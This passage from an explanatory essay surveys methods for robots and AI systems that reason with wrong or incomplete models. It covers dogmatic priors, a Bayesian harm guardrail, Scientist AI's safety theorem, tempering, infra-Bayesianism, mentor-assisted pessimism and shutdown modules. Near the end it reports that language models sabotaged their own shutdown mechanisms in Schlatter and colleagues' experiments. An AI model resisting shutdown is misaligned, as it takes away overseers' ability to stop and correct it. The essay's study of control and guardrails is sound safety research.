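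Assuming logical omniscience also distorts the value of correction. Suppose a robot has measured every room in Ana's home and is about to move a bookcase when she tells it that the bookcase won't fit through the door. An ideal Bayesian would already have worked this out from its measurements, so it would learn nothing about the door from her. A robot that had not done the calculation could avoid a wasted trip by listening to her. In this respect a bounded robot has more reason to listen than an ideal one, but the standard theory can't represent that reason.

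*Logical Induction* (2016) offers a standard for reasoners that have not worked out everything that follows from what they know. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at the reasoner's prices.

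For example, suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for digits it has not yet calculated. A trader who buys one share per digit receives $1 about 10% of the time, and so gains about 5 cents per digit on average. This profit grows without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually raise its price. The price should settle near 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits better.

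Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors often reach good probabilities long before a proof is available, and that they come to strongly trust their own reasoning. This trust partly addresses Neth's concern about agents that doubt their own updating, though it falls short of the certainty Good assumed.

The logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited profits for those who bet against the inductor. A logical inductor could lose a million dollars before its prices improved, so the criterion doesn't guarantee that its next decision will be good. *Logical Induction* compares the approach with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run, rather than with fast methods of approximate inference. Logical induction is also mainly a theory of belief, so a robot would still need a rule for deciding when to ask a human.

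### A prior that prevents learning

Now suppose that an agent has unlimited computation and the truth in its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that it can still fail to learn, because of a *dogmatic prior*. This prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one way to construct it:

1. Choose a policy that a computer could carry out.
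2. For each possible environment, include a second version that behaves identically as long as AIXI follows the policy. If AIXI ever departs from it, the reward is 0 forever, which the proof calls "hell".
3. Give the second version much more prior probability than the first.

Suppose the policy is never to ask people anything. This earns 0.3 per step, while asking would in fact earn 0.9. If AIXI is 99% sure that asking leads to hell, where it earns nothing, it values asking at 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 per step and never asks. It also never learns that it is wrong, because the world where asking leads to hell looks identical to the real one until it asks. It would ask only if it expected to earn less than 0.009 per step by staying silent.

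If AIXI has a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some prior of this general kind. Designers would presumably not choose a dogmatic prior on purpose. But the first premise needs more than a prior that gives the truth a positive probability, because AIXI has such a prior here and still never consults people. The prior must also make it worthwhile for the agent to test its beliefs about what happens when it consults them.

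### Five copies of one report

The third premise is true in the sense that small errors in value cause only small losses. If a robot estimates the value of every action to within δ, the action it chooses is at most 2δ worse than the best one, because it can overrate its choice by at most δ and underrate the best action by at most δ. But small errors can still change whether the robot defers. When the robot in Ana's study is 99% sure that the papers are clutter, asking gains only 0.08 even if she never errs, so an error of 0.05 in each of the two values could stop it from asking.

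Shortcuts that save computation can also cause large errors. Suppose the tidying robot starts with even odds and receives five messages saying that Ana's papers are clutter. Such a message is four times as likely if the papers are clutter as if they are not. The robot treats the messages as independent and multiplies the odds by four each time, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. But four of the messages are copies of the first, so the correct odds are 4 to 1.

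The robot has good reason to assume the messages are independent, because it then needs only one probability per message under each hypothesis. To allow for every possible connection between five messages, it would need a probability for each of 2⁵ = 32 combinations under each hypothesis. With 30 messages, there would be more than a billion combinations.

With the same payoffs of 10 and −8, the shortcut has these effects:

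| | Counts the copies once | Counts all five |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the papers are clutter | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of acting | 6.40 | 9.98 |
| Value of deferring if Ana errs 5% of the time | 7.52 | 9.49 |
| Highest error rate at which the robot defers | 17% | 0.08% |

The robot that counts all five messages throws the papers out without asking. It expects Ana to gain 0.49 from this, but she actually loses 1.12.

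Both ways of counting lead to the same best guess, so testing the robot's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Testing its calibration would, because the robot would be wrong about one in five of the boxes it was 99.9% sure of. Deference is sensitive to this kind of error because the highest error rate the robot tolerates is 8 / (10 × odds + 8), which falls almost in inverse proportion to the odds. Underconfidence is less dangerous here. At odds of 2 to 1, the robot would tolerate an error rate of 29% and merely ask too often.

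*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty, because such systems may disable their own off switches.

### Choosing a program instead of imitating an ideal

Defenders of the Bayesian ideal can reply that they need it to recognise such mistakes. Applying Bayes' rule with a correct account of where the messages came from shows that 1,024 to 1 is too high. Engineers can also compare an approximate method with exact calculation on small problems before they use it on large ones. These uses make the ideal a standard for judging approximations, but having that standard does not ensure that a system meets it.

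*Resource-rational analysis*, an approach from cognitive science, looks for the way of thinking that brings the most reward after subtracting the value of the time and effort it uses. If the tidying robot checks whether the messages share a source, it gains 1.12 when they do. If only one in ten such boxes comes with copied messages, the check gains 0.112 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that. But to decide whether to check, the robot needs to know how often people copy messages, and making that decision also takes thought.

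The designer can do some of this thinking in advance. In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea of *bounded optimality* in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would achieve higher average utility in the same class of environments. They show how to construct such programs for certain kinds of agent. They also define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which roughly requires a program to do at least as well as any other program on sufficiently complex problems when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

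A bounded-optimal program need not resemble a Bayesian agent. When the five messages are copies, a robot that always asks Ana earns 7.52 without needing to calculate any probabilities, while one that counts the messages and acts earns 6.40.

However, bounded optimality does not always favour asking. If the five messages are independent, acting is better by 0.49. For always asking to earn more than counting and acting, the messages must be copies in at least 31% of the boxes with five matching messages. If copying is rarer, the better of the two programs never asks, even though Ana would have stopped some of its mistakes.

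Bounded optimality avoids the second and third premises because the designer no longer has to assume that imitating an ideal agent will produce good behaviour. But the designer must still specify the environments and what people value. If the designer wrongly believes that people rarely copy messages, the resulting program will be the best one for a world where copying is rare.

### A guardrail that listens to the most worried theory

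Bayesian beliefs can also be used to restrain an agent that has no wish to be corrected. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a *guardrail* that blocks an action if the action seems too likely to cause harm. The guardrail considers many theories of the world. If it averaged their predictions, a true theory that predicted harm could be outvoted, so one version works as follows:

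1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, given the data.
2. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It blocks the action if any theory it has kept puts the chance of harm above a fixed limit.

Suppose there are four theories:

| Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Kept at α = 0.1? | Kept at α = 0.05? |
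|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | yes | yes |
| 30% | 2% | yes | yes |
| 8% | 40% | no | yes |
| 2% | 90% | no | no |

The average chance of harm is 6.2%. The guardrail's estimate is 40% at α = 0.05 but 2% at α = 0.1, so the guardrail can be less cautious than a simple average if α is too high.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand, a designer who wants to be 95% sure of this would need α below 0.00005. The guardrail's risk estimate would then account for some very improbable theories.

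The guardrail was tested on a simulated ten-lever gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

This approach does not depend on the agent valuing correction, so Neth's objections do not apply to it. But its guarantee requires the prior to give the true theory positive probability. Otherwise the guardrail may settle on the theory that fits the data best overall, which can be badly wrong about rare disasters.

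The guarantee also requires correct posteriors. Suppose α is 0.01 and five copies of one report suggest that an action is safe, each with the same odds as in Ana's study. If the guardrail counts the report once, the theory that the action is harmful has a probability of 20%, and the guardrail blocks the action. If it counts all five copies, the theory's probability falls to 0.1%, so the guardrail discards the theory and allows the action. Bengio and colleagues list estimating posteriors efficiently and correcting for approximation errors as open problems, and ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

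### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety argument for the core of Scientist AI, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its developers would train the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior and would never reward it for the effects of its answers.

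The training data would separate facts from claims. A web page stating that the Earth is flat would enter the data only as evidence that someone wrote it, together with the source and date. This could help with copied reports, because a good enough Predictor might recognise that five messages had one origin.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's hypotheses include at least one correct model of the world. They defend this assumption by allowing hypotheses of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. This makes the assumption more plausible, but a correct model may still be too large for any real machine to find or use.

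They also consider how the Predictor's answers affect the world it is predicting. Suppose that announcing a probability q of a bank run makes the real probability 0.2 + 0.5q. The only accurate announcement is then q = 0.4. But if depositors panic whenever the announced probability is below 50% and stay calm otherwise, no announcement is accurate. The software around the Predictor would then choose the answer closest to being consistent, or withhold one.

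According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The 2026 paper proves a weaker claim: with enough training, it becomes rare for the Predictor to be, say, more than 95% sure of something when the correct posterior is below 90%. A Predictor that counted five copies as independent, and so assigned 99.9% instead of 80%, would be making this kind of error. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask. It does not establish how much training is enough, and answers about unusual disasters may be among the last to improve.

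**Hidden goals.** The main safety theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor whose errors work together to cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

They group Predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could refute an estimate of R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

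Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 crucial replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and stress that the theorem does not assume independence.

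The estimate does assume that the mistakes are independent, though, and it changes greatly if they have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 fails to recognise emotional dependence that builds up slowly, and therefore approves all 10,000 replies. The share of dangerous Predictors is then at least one in 10,000. Like the tidying robot's calculation, the estimate would be wrong because it treated connected events as independent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with common ways of being wrong.

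Critics object that exact posteriors are impossible to compute. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors do not give the Predictor a motive to steer the world. This is a good answer to fears about hidden goals, but the tidying robot overruled Ana without having one. The paper's safety argument does not cover harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also judges danger by the ideal posterior, so a Predictor that misses a hazard can count as safe if the ideal posterior misses it too. The paper recommends safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high, but a Predictor that is wrongly certain would still answer.

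In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio argued that an honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that reliable in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. The July paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor. If such an agent had to decide for itself whether to accept correction, Neth's objections would apply again.

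*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls. These would need their own evidence to catch a mistake like the tidying robot's. A second system that read the same five messages and assumed they were independent would also conclude that the papers were clutter.

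## Methods for acting on a model that may be wrong

A second system can't catch mistakes that come from assumptions it shares with the robot. Designers who suspect a model is wrong but don't know where have other options. The robot can check whether any of its hypotheses fits, and learn less when none does. It can also learn more slowly from everything, plan for many models at once, or assume the worst and ask for help. Engineers can also give people a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on what the robot has learned.

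### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Most robots that use the noisily rational model hold β fixed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β together with θ. They treat a low estimate of β, which means the person seems to act at random under every hypothesis, as a sign that the robot may lack a hypothesis that explains the person's behavior.

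Suppose Dora orders a drink every morning. A robot's model assumes that she prefers either coffee or tea, and that her favourite is worth 1 more to her than the other. It starts with equal probabilities for the two preferences, and for β being 0, 1 or 3. In fact, Dora has no preference and joins the shorter queue.

| Coffees in ten orders | Average inferred β | Probability that she prefers coffee | Same, with β fixed at 3 |
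|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 62% | 99.8% |

At β = 0, every order is equally likely whatever she wants, so her orders carry no information and the robot keeps its prior. The posterior over her preferences therefore flattens as β falls towards 0. The method fails in the case shown in the top row. If the coffee queue happens to be shorter ten mornings running, the robot's model fits very well and the robot becomes almost certain of something false.

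Bobu and colleagues found both effects with a real robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. Its model had only three features, which were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the arm inferred the right goal with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, β was low for every goal. But from a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the arm confidently inferred from these that the person cared about the laptop.

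The method can also raise false alarms. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the arm's definition of the feature called for lowering it immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor fit, even though the arm's model included the feature. The arm needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the goal clearly.

The arm needs a faster test for corrections made in the middle of a task. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the real push was much harder than necessary, the person was probably trying to change something else. In a study with 12 more participants, this method brought the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed β did when the correction concerned a missing feature, and made no significant difference otherwise. Participants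 noticed less unintended learning, but the arm still had not learned what they were trying to teach it, and they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot has little confidence that its model can explain a correction, it could stop and ask, or in some settings ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it would be dangerous if the correction were an order to stop. In Milli and colleagues' burn-in test, a robot whose model can't explain its orders keeps obeying them. A designer can combine the two approaches, so that the robot learns little about θ from a correction it can't explain but still obeys it.

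Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to collision avoidance in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot uses β to predict where people will walk. When someone moves unexpectedly, its estimate of β falls, its predictions spread out, and it leaves more room. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. Some walkers stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's map. The version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance from them and reached its target sooner than versions with a fixed high or low β. When people walked to a destination the quadcopter didn't know about, this version kept about the same distance as the others but reached its target several seconds sooner.

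Because the walks were recordings, the people could not react to the quadcopter. Its 1% limit on collision risk applies only to the riskiest moment of a flight, so a path with ten moments of 1% risk would pass, although its total risk could be close to 10%. Fisac and colleagues reply that the quadcopter keeps revising its path as new predictions arrive.

Recent work has made these methods faster and extended their uses. Robots using earlier versions moved slowly and handled at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) make 125 predictions a second by running many sampled futures in parallel, and their robot moved safely among several people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot identify which features people have demonstrated too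 little, explain this in words and ask for new demonstrations. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better than when it asked at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of behaviours for a person to compare, since comparing takes less effort than demonstrating. However, a robot can ask about a neglected feature only if that feature is already on its list of features.

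### Giving every observation less weight

A robot can also guard against overconfidence without looking for a poor fit. It updates by a weakened form of Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Ordinary Bayes has η = 1, and at η = 0 the robot never moves from its prior. Statisticians call the use of a power below 1 *tempering*. Consider the robot that watched Ben go to the right-hand door, where each trip favoured coffee by 9 to 1:

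| Trips to the right | Odds for coffee at η = 1 | Odds for coffee at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 100 | about 10⁹⁵ to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

After ten trips the tempered robot is only 90% sure, so it still has a reason to ask Ben what he wants. But if Ben has the doors mixed up, it ends up just as wrong as the other robot, after ten times as many trips. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows much more generally that if both kinds of posterior converge, they converge on the same hypotheses, even when all the hypotheses are false.

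Tempering is more useful when ordinary Bayes would take far too long to reach its best hypothesis, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's curve-fitting experiment. Their method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η, uses each to predict every observation from the earlier ones, and keeps the value that predicts best. In that experiment it chose about 0.4. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes. Choosing η by Bayes' rule worked much less well because it left the learner's curves too complex.

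In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed another way to choose η, using a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish between values of η in a standard linear model with bell-curve noise.

A single η also can't, in general, correct the uncertainty about every parameter (*Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, 2026). Suppose the robot in Ana's study receives five copies of one message about her papers and five independent messages about her books, each favouring "clutter" by 4 to 1. With η = 0.2, it reaches odds of 4 to 1 for both. Those odds are correct for the papers, but the correct odds for the books are 1,024 to 1.

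### Planning for a set of models

Tempering changes how fast a robot learns, but the robot still plans with the same transition function. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from an expert whose actions have different effects from the robot's.

Suppose Ana doesn't mind stains, so she crosses the rug every morning and spills one cup in ten. A steadier robot would never spill by accident. But some algorithms look for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. To match Ana, this robot would have to pour one cup in ten onto the rug on purpose.

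Viano and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which a good final state earns 1 per step and a bad one −1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always reaches the good state earns 9. One that copies an expert who misses it one time in ten earns only 7.2. More generally, they prove that

loss from the mismatch ≤ γ R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here Δ measures the difference between the two transition functions, as in Hong and colleagues' formula. With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 9, on a scale from −10 to 10. This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative theorems because it concerns how well the robot acts in its own environment, not whether it has found the right reward to use elsewhere.

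Their remedy is to imagine an opponent who, at each step, takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent who takes control one time in ten accounts for all the bad outcomes, so the robot's own policy can always aim for the good state and the loss disappears. Training against this opponent prepares the robot for the worst transition function within a certain distance of its own.

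In simulated grids, the standard algorithm did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust algorithm performed nearly as well as a robot that knew the true reward. When the mismatch was small, the robust algorithm sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The robust algorithm also needs an opponent of roughly the right strength. If the opponent is too weak, the expert's dynamics fall outside the set the algorithm allows for, and the losses grow again. An opponent that is too strong makes the robot more cautious than necessary. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) applies a similar worst-case approach to learning from a fixed set of recordings.

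### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a general theory for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. In *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of a set and values a policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them.

The hypothesis "the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7" would have been true, though vague, for the robot that watched a fair coin. A hypothesis can also leave most of the world unspecified. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of just one recommended action in each state and allow anything to follow from the others. Realizability normally requires one hypothesis to be exactly right, but here the truth only has to lie within the set of possibilities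 that one hypothesis allows. This condition is much easier to satisfy but can still fail, since a range such as 0.55 to 0.7 would exclude the fair coin.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a light will turn red or green with equal probability. If it turns red, the robot can bet or decline. It considers two models, A and B:

| | Reward if green | Reward if red and it bets | Reward if red and it declines |
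|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Before the robot sees the light, planning to bet is worth 5 under both models. Planning to decline is worth 7 under A and 2 under B, so the robot plans to bet because betting has the better worst case. But once the light is red, betting could earn 0 and declining is sure to earn 4. A robot that looked only at the remaining outcomes would switch to declining, the plan it had judged worse.

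Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by carrying forward the value of outcomes that didn't happen. For the green light, the robot carries forward 0.5 × 10 = 5 under model A and 0 under model B. It also still weights the rewards after red by one-half. Betting is then still worth 5 in the worst case and declining is worth 2, so the robot keeps to its plan. If each set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

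The theory includes theorems on consistent updating, on what such agents can learn, and on *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Working agents came much later. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes its agent as the first proof of concept and tests it on a choice between two levers that pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability of being in a risky world, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent had no such probability. The table shows the Bayesian agents that always chose the lever with the higher expected reward.

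| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the harm done by a bad prior, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent with a good one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times the Bayesian agent's. The title's claim therefore holds only for the worst case. The test also provides little evidence about missing hypotheses, because both agents' hypotheses included the trap from the start.

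In another test, the agent knew only a range for each lever's chance of paying out. It always chose the lever with the better worst case, and would have kept choosing it no matter how often the other one paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might be setting the chances, but in an ordinary home the agent would be ignoring useful evidence. It also handles only small sets of hypotheses and single choices where the state doesn't change, so it could not yet plan a route through Ana's kitchen.

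### Assuming the worst and asking for help

An agent that always assumes the worst may never find out that something is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this by giving a pessimistic agent a mentor, who could be a person. At each step:

1. The agent keeps its most probable world models until they cover a share c of its belief, such as 95%.
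2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these worlds.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst-case figure, by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if the worst-case figure is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent never causes this event for the first time is at least

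1 − (1 − c) / (w × r)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world. The proof uses a hypothetical copy of that world in which the reward is zero forever once the event happens, and r is the copy's prior probability divided by w. The agent cannot distinguish the two worlds by observation until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the copy among its models and avoids the event. If w is one in a thousand and r is one-tenth, a 99% guarantee requires c to be 99.9999%.

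The dogmatic prior that stopped AIXI from ever consulting people relied on the same kind of imaginary hell. In this method, that hell protects people, because the agent can learn about new actions by letting the mentor try them.

Designers don't have to know what the disaster is or be able to define it, which makes the theorem attractive. But it has demanding conditions:

- The agent's world models must include the true world. This is realizability again, though Cohen and Hutter point out that the set could contain every world a computer can simulate.
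- Recognising the event must not take more computation than the agent's class of world models allows.
- The mentor must not cause the event. Once it has happened, the theorem no longer protects against it.
- The agent must be able to compute its beliefs, which is intractable unless its set of models is very simple.

The agent also pays for its safety by avoiding harmless and even useful novelties until the mentor tries them.

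In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that needs no prior over worlds and asks a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those it has already met. They prove that both its total loss compared with the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are permanent. No agent could guarantee this without help or some other assumption, because an untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent disaster.

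The guarantee requires a similarity measure that correctly reflects when a lesson from one situation applies to another. It also weakens as situations vary along more dimensions. With n dimensions, the total loss over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the loss over 10,000 steps is 1,000 with one dimension and about 6,600 with ten. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act.

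### A switch outside the learned model

Asking for help works only if the robot can detect when it needs help. Carey's hard-coded module would let a person intervene whether or not the robot detects that need. Some robots already have a separately analysed safety component. Before Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter flies, a method called FaSTrack calculates the farthest it can stray from any planned path, and the planner leaves at least that much room. This limit depends on the engineers' model of how the quadcopter flies and on the wind staying within assumed bounds, but not on how well the quadcopter predicts people's movements.

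A shutdown module would likewise rest on a few assumptions:

- **The order must reach it.** A physical button is safer than a spoken "stop" that a learned speech model has to recognise.
- **The rest of the system must not be able to disable it or go around it.** The language models that sabotaged their shutdown mechanisms in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments could do so because those mechanisms were within their reach.
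- **Stopping must be safe.** A quadcopter that cuts its motors may fall on someone, so the module needs a safe way to stop and a correct model of what stopping does.
- **Someone must notice the problem in time.** At its top planning speed of 0.25 metres per second, the quadcopter would travel 25 centimetres while a person took one second to react. A person may never react at all to an assistant that hides its error messages.

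Even then, the module will obey mistaken orders, like those of the toddler in the driverless car.

### Five remedies on one rug

In the earlier example, crossing Ana's rug never spills coffee in the robot's world model, and none of the robot's hypotheses includes a spill. Ana hates stains (θ = 20) and takes the hallway every morning.

| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| infer β | it notices that Ana's behaviour doesn't fit, but still crosses unless doubt makes it ask |
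| temper the update | nothing changes, and it crosses |
| plan for a set of models | it takes the hallway if the set allows enough spills |
| be pessimistic and ask | it crosses if it considers only its own models, but may ask if the situation looks unfamiliar |
| shutdown module | it stops if Ana sees it and presses the button in time |

The robot that infers β values crossing at 10 and going round at 8, so Ana seems to choose the worse route every day. If it starts with equal probabilities for β = 0, 1 and 3, it assigns 99.9% probability to β = 0 after five trips. But the robot has learned only that its model doesn't explain her choices. Tempering can't help, because raising two equal likelihoods to the same power leaves them equal.

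If the robot plans for a set of models, the size of that set determines its route. Even if the robot assumes that Ana hates stains, a set that allows at most one spill in 20 makes crossing worth at least 8.5, so the robot crosses. If the set allows up to one spill in ten, the worst case is 7, and the robot takes the hallway. Widening the set won't help if the robot has no way to represent a stain.

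Cohen and Hutter's guarantee doesn't cover this robot, because the true world is not among its models. Even the worst case in its models is a safe crossing, and following Ana looks worse than acting alone. Plaut and colleagues' agent could do better, since carrying coffee onto a rug for the first time might be unfamiliar enough to make it ask for help. But it would need a similarity measure that separates rugs from bare floors, and a designer who forgot about spills might also have left out that distinction.

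The most promising combination is to have the robot ask a question when β is low, and to keep the button in case it doesn't ask. Ana could then tell the robot to use the hallway, and the robot wouldn't have to understand why. If she moved the rug, it would still need a better model to choose well for itself.

The 2026 tests provide little evidence about whether such a combination would work, because the trap in Aryal and colleagues' experiment was among the agent's hypotheses, and Merker and colleagues' robot asked about features it already had. The older experiments with the robot arm and the quadcopter are closer to Ana's case because the robots' models were missing something, although in the arm experiment a laptop in the right place was enough to hide what was missing.
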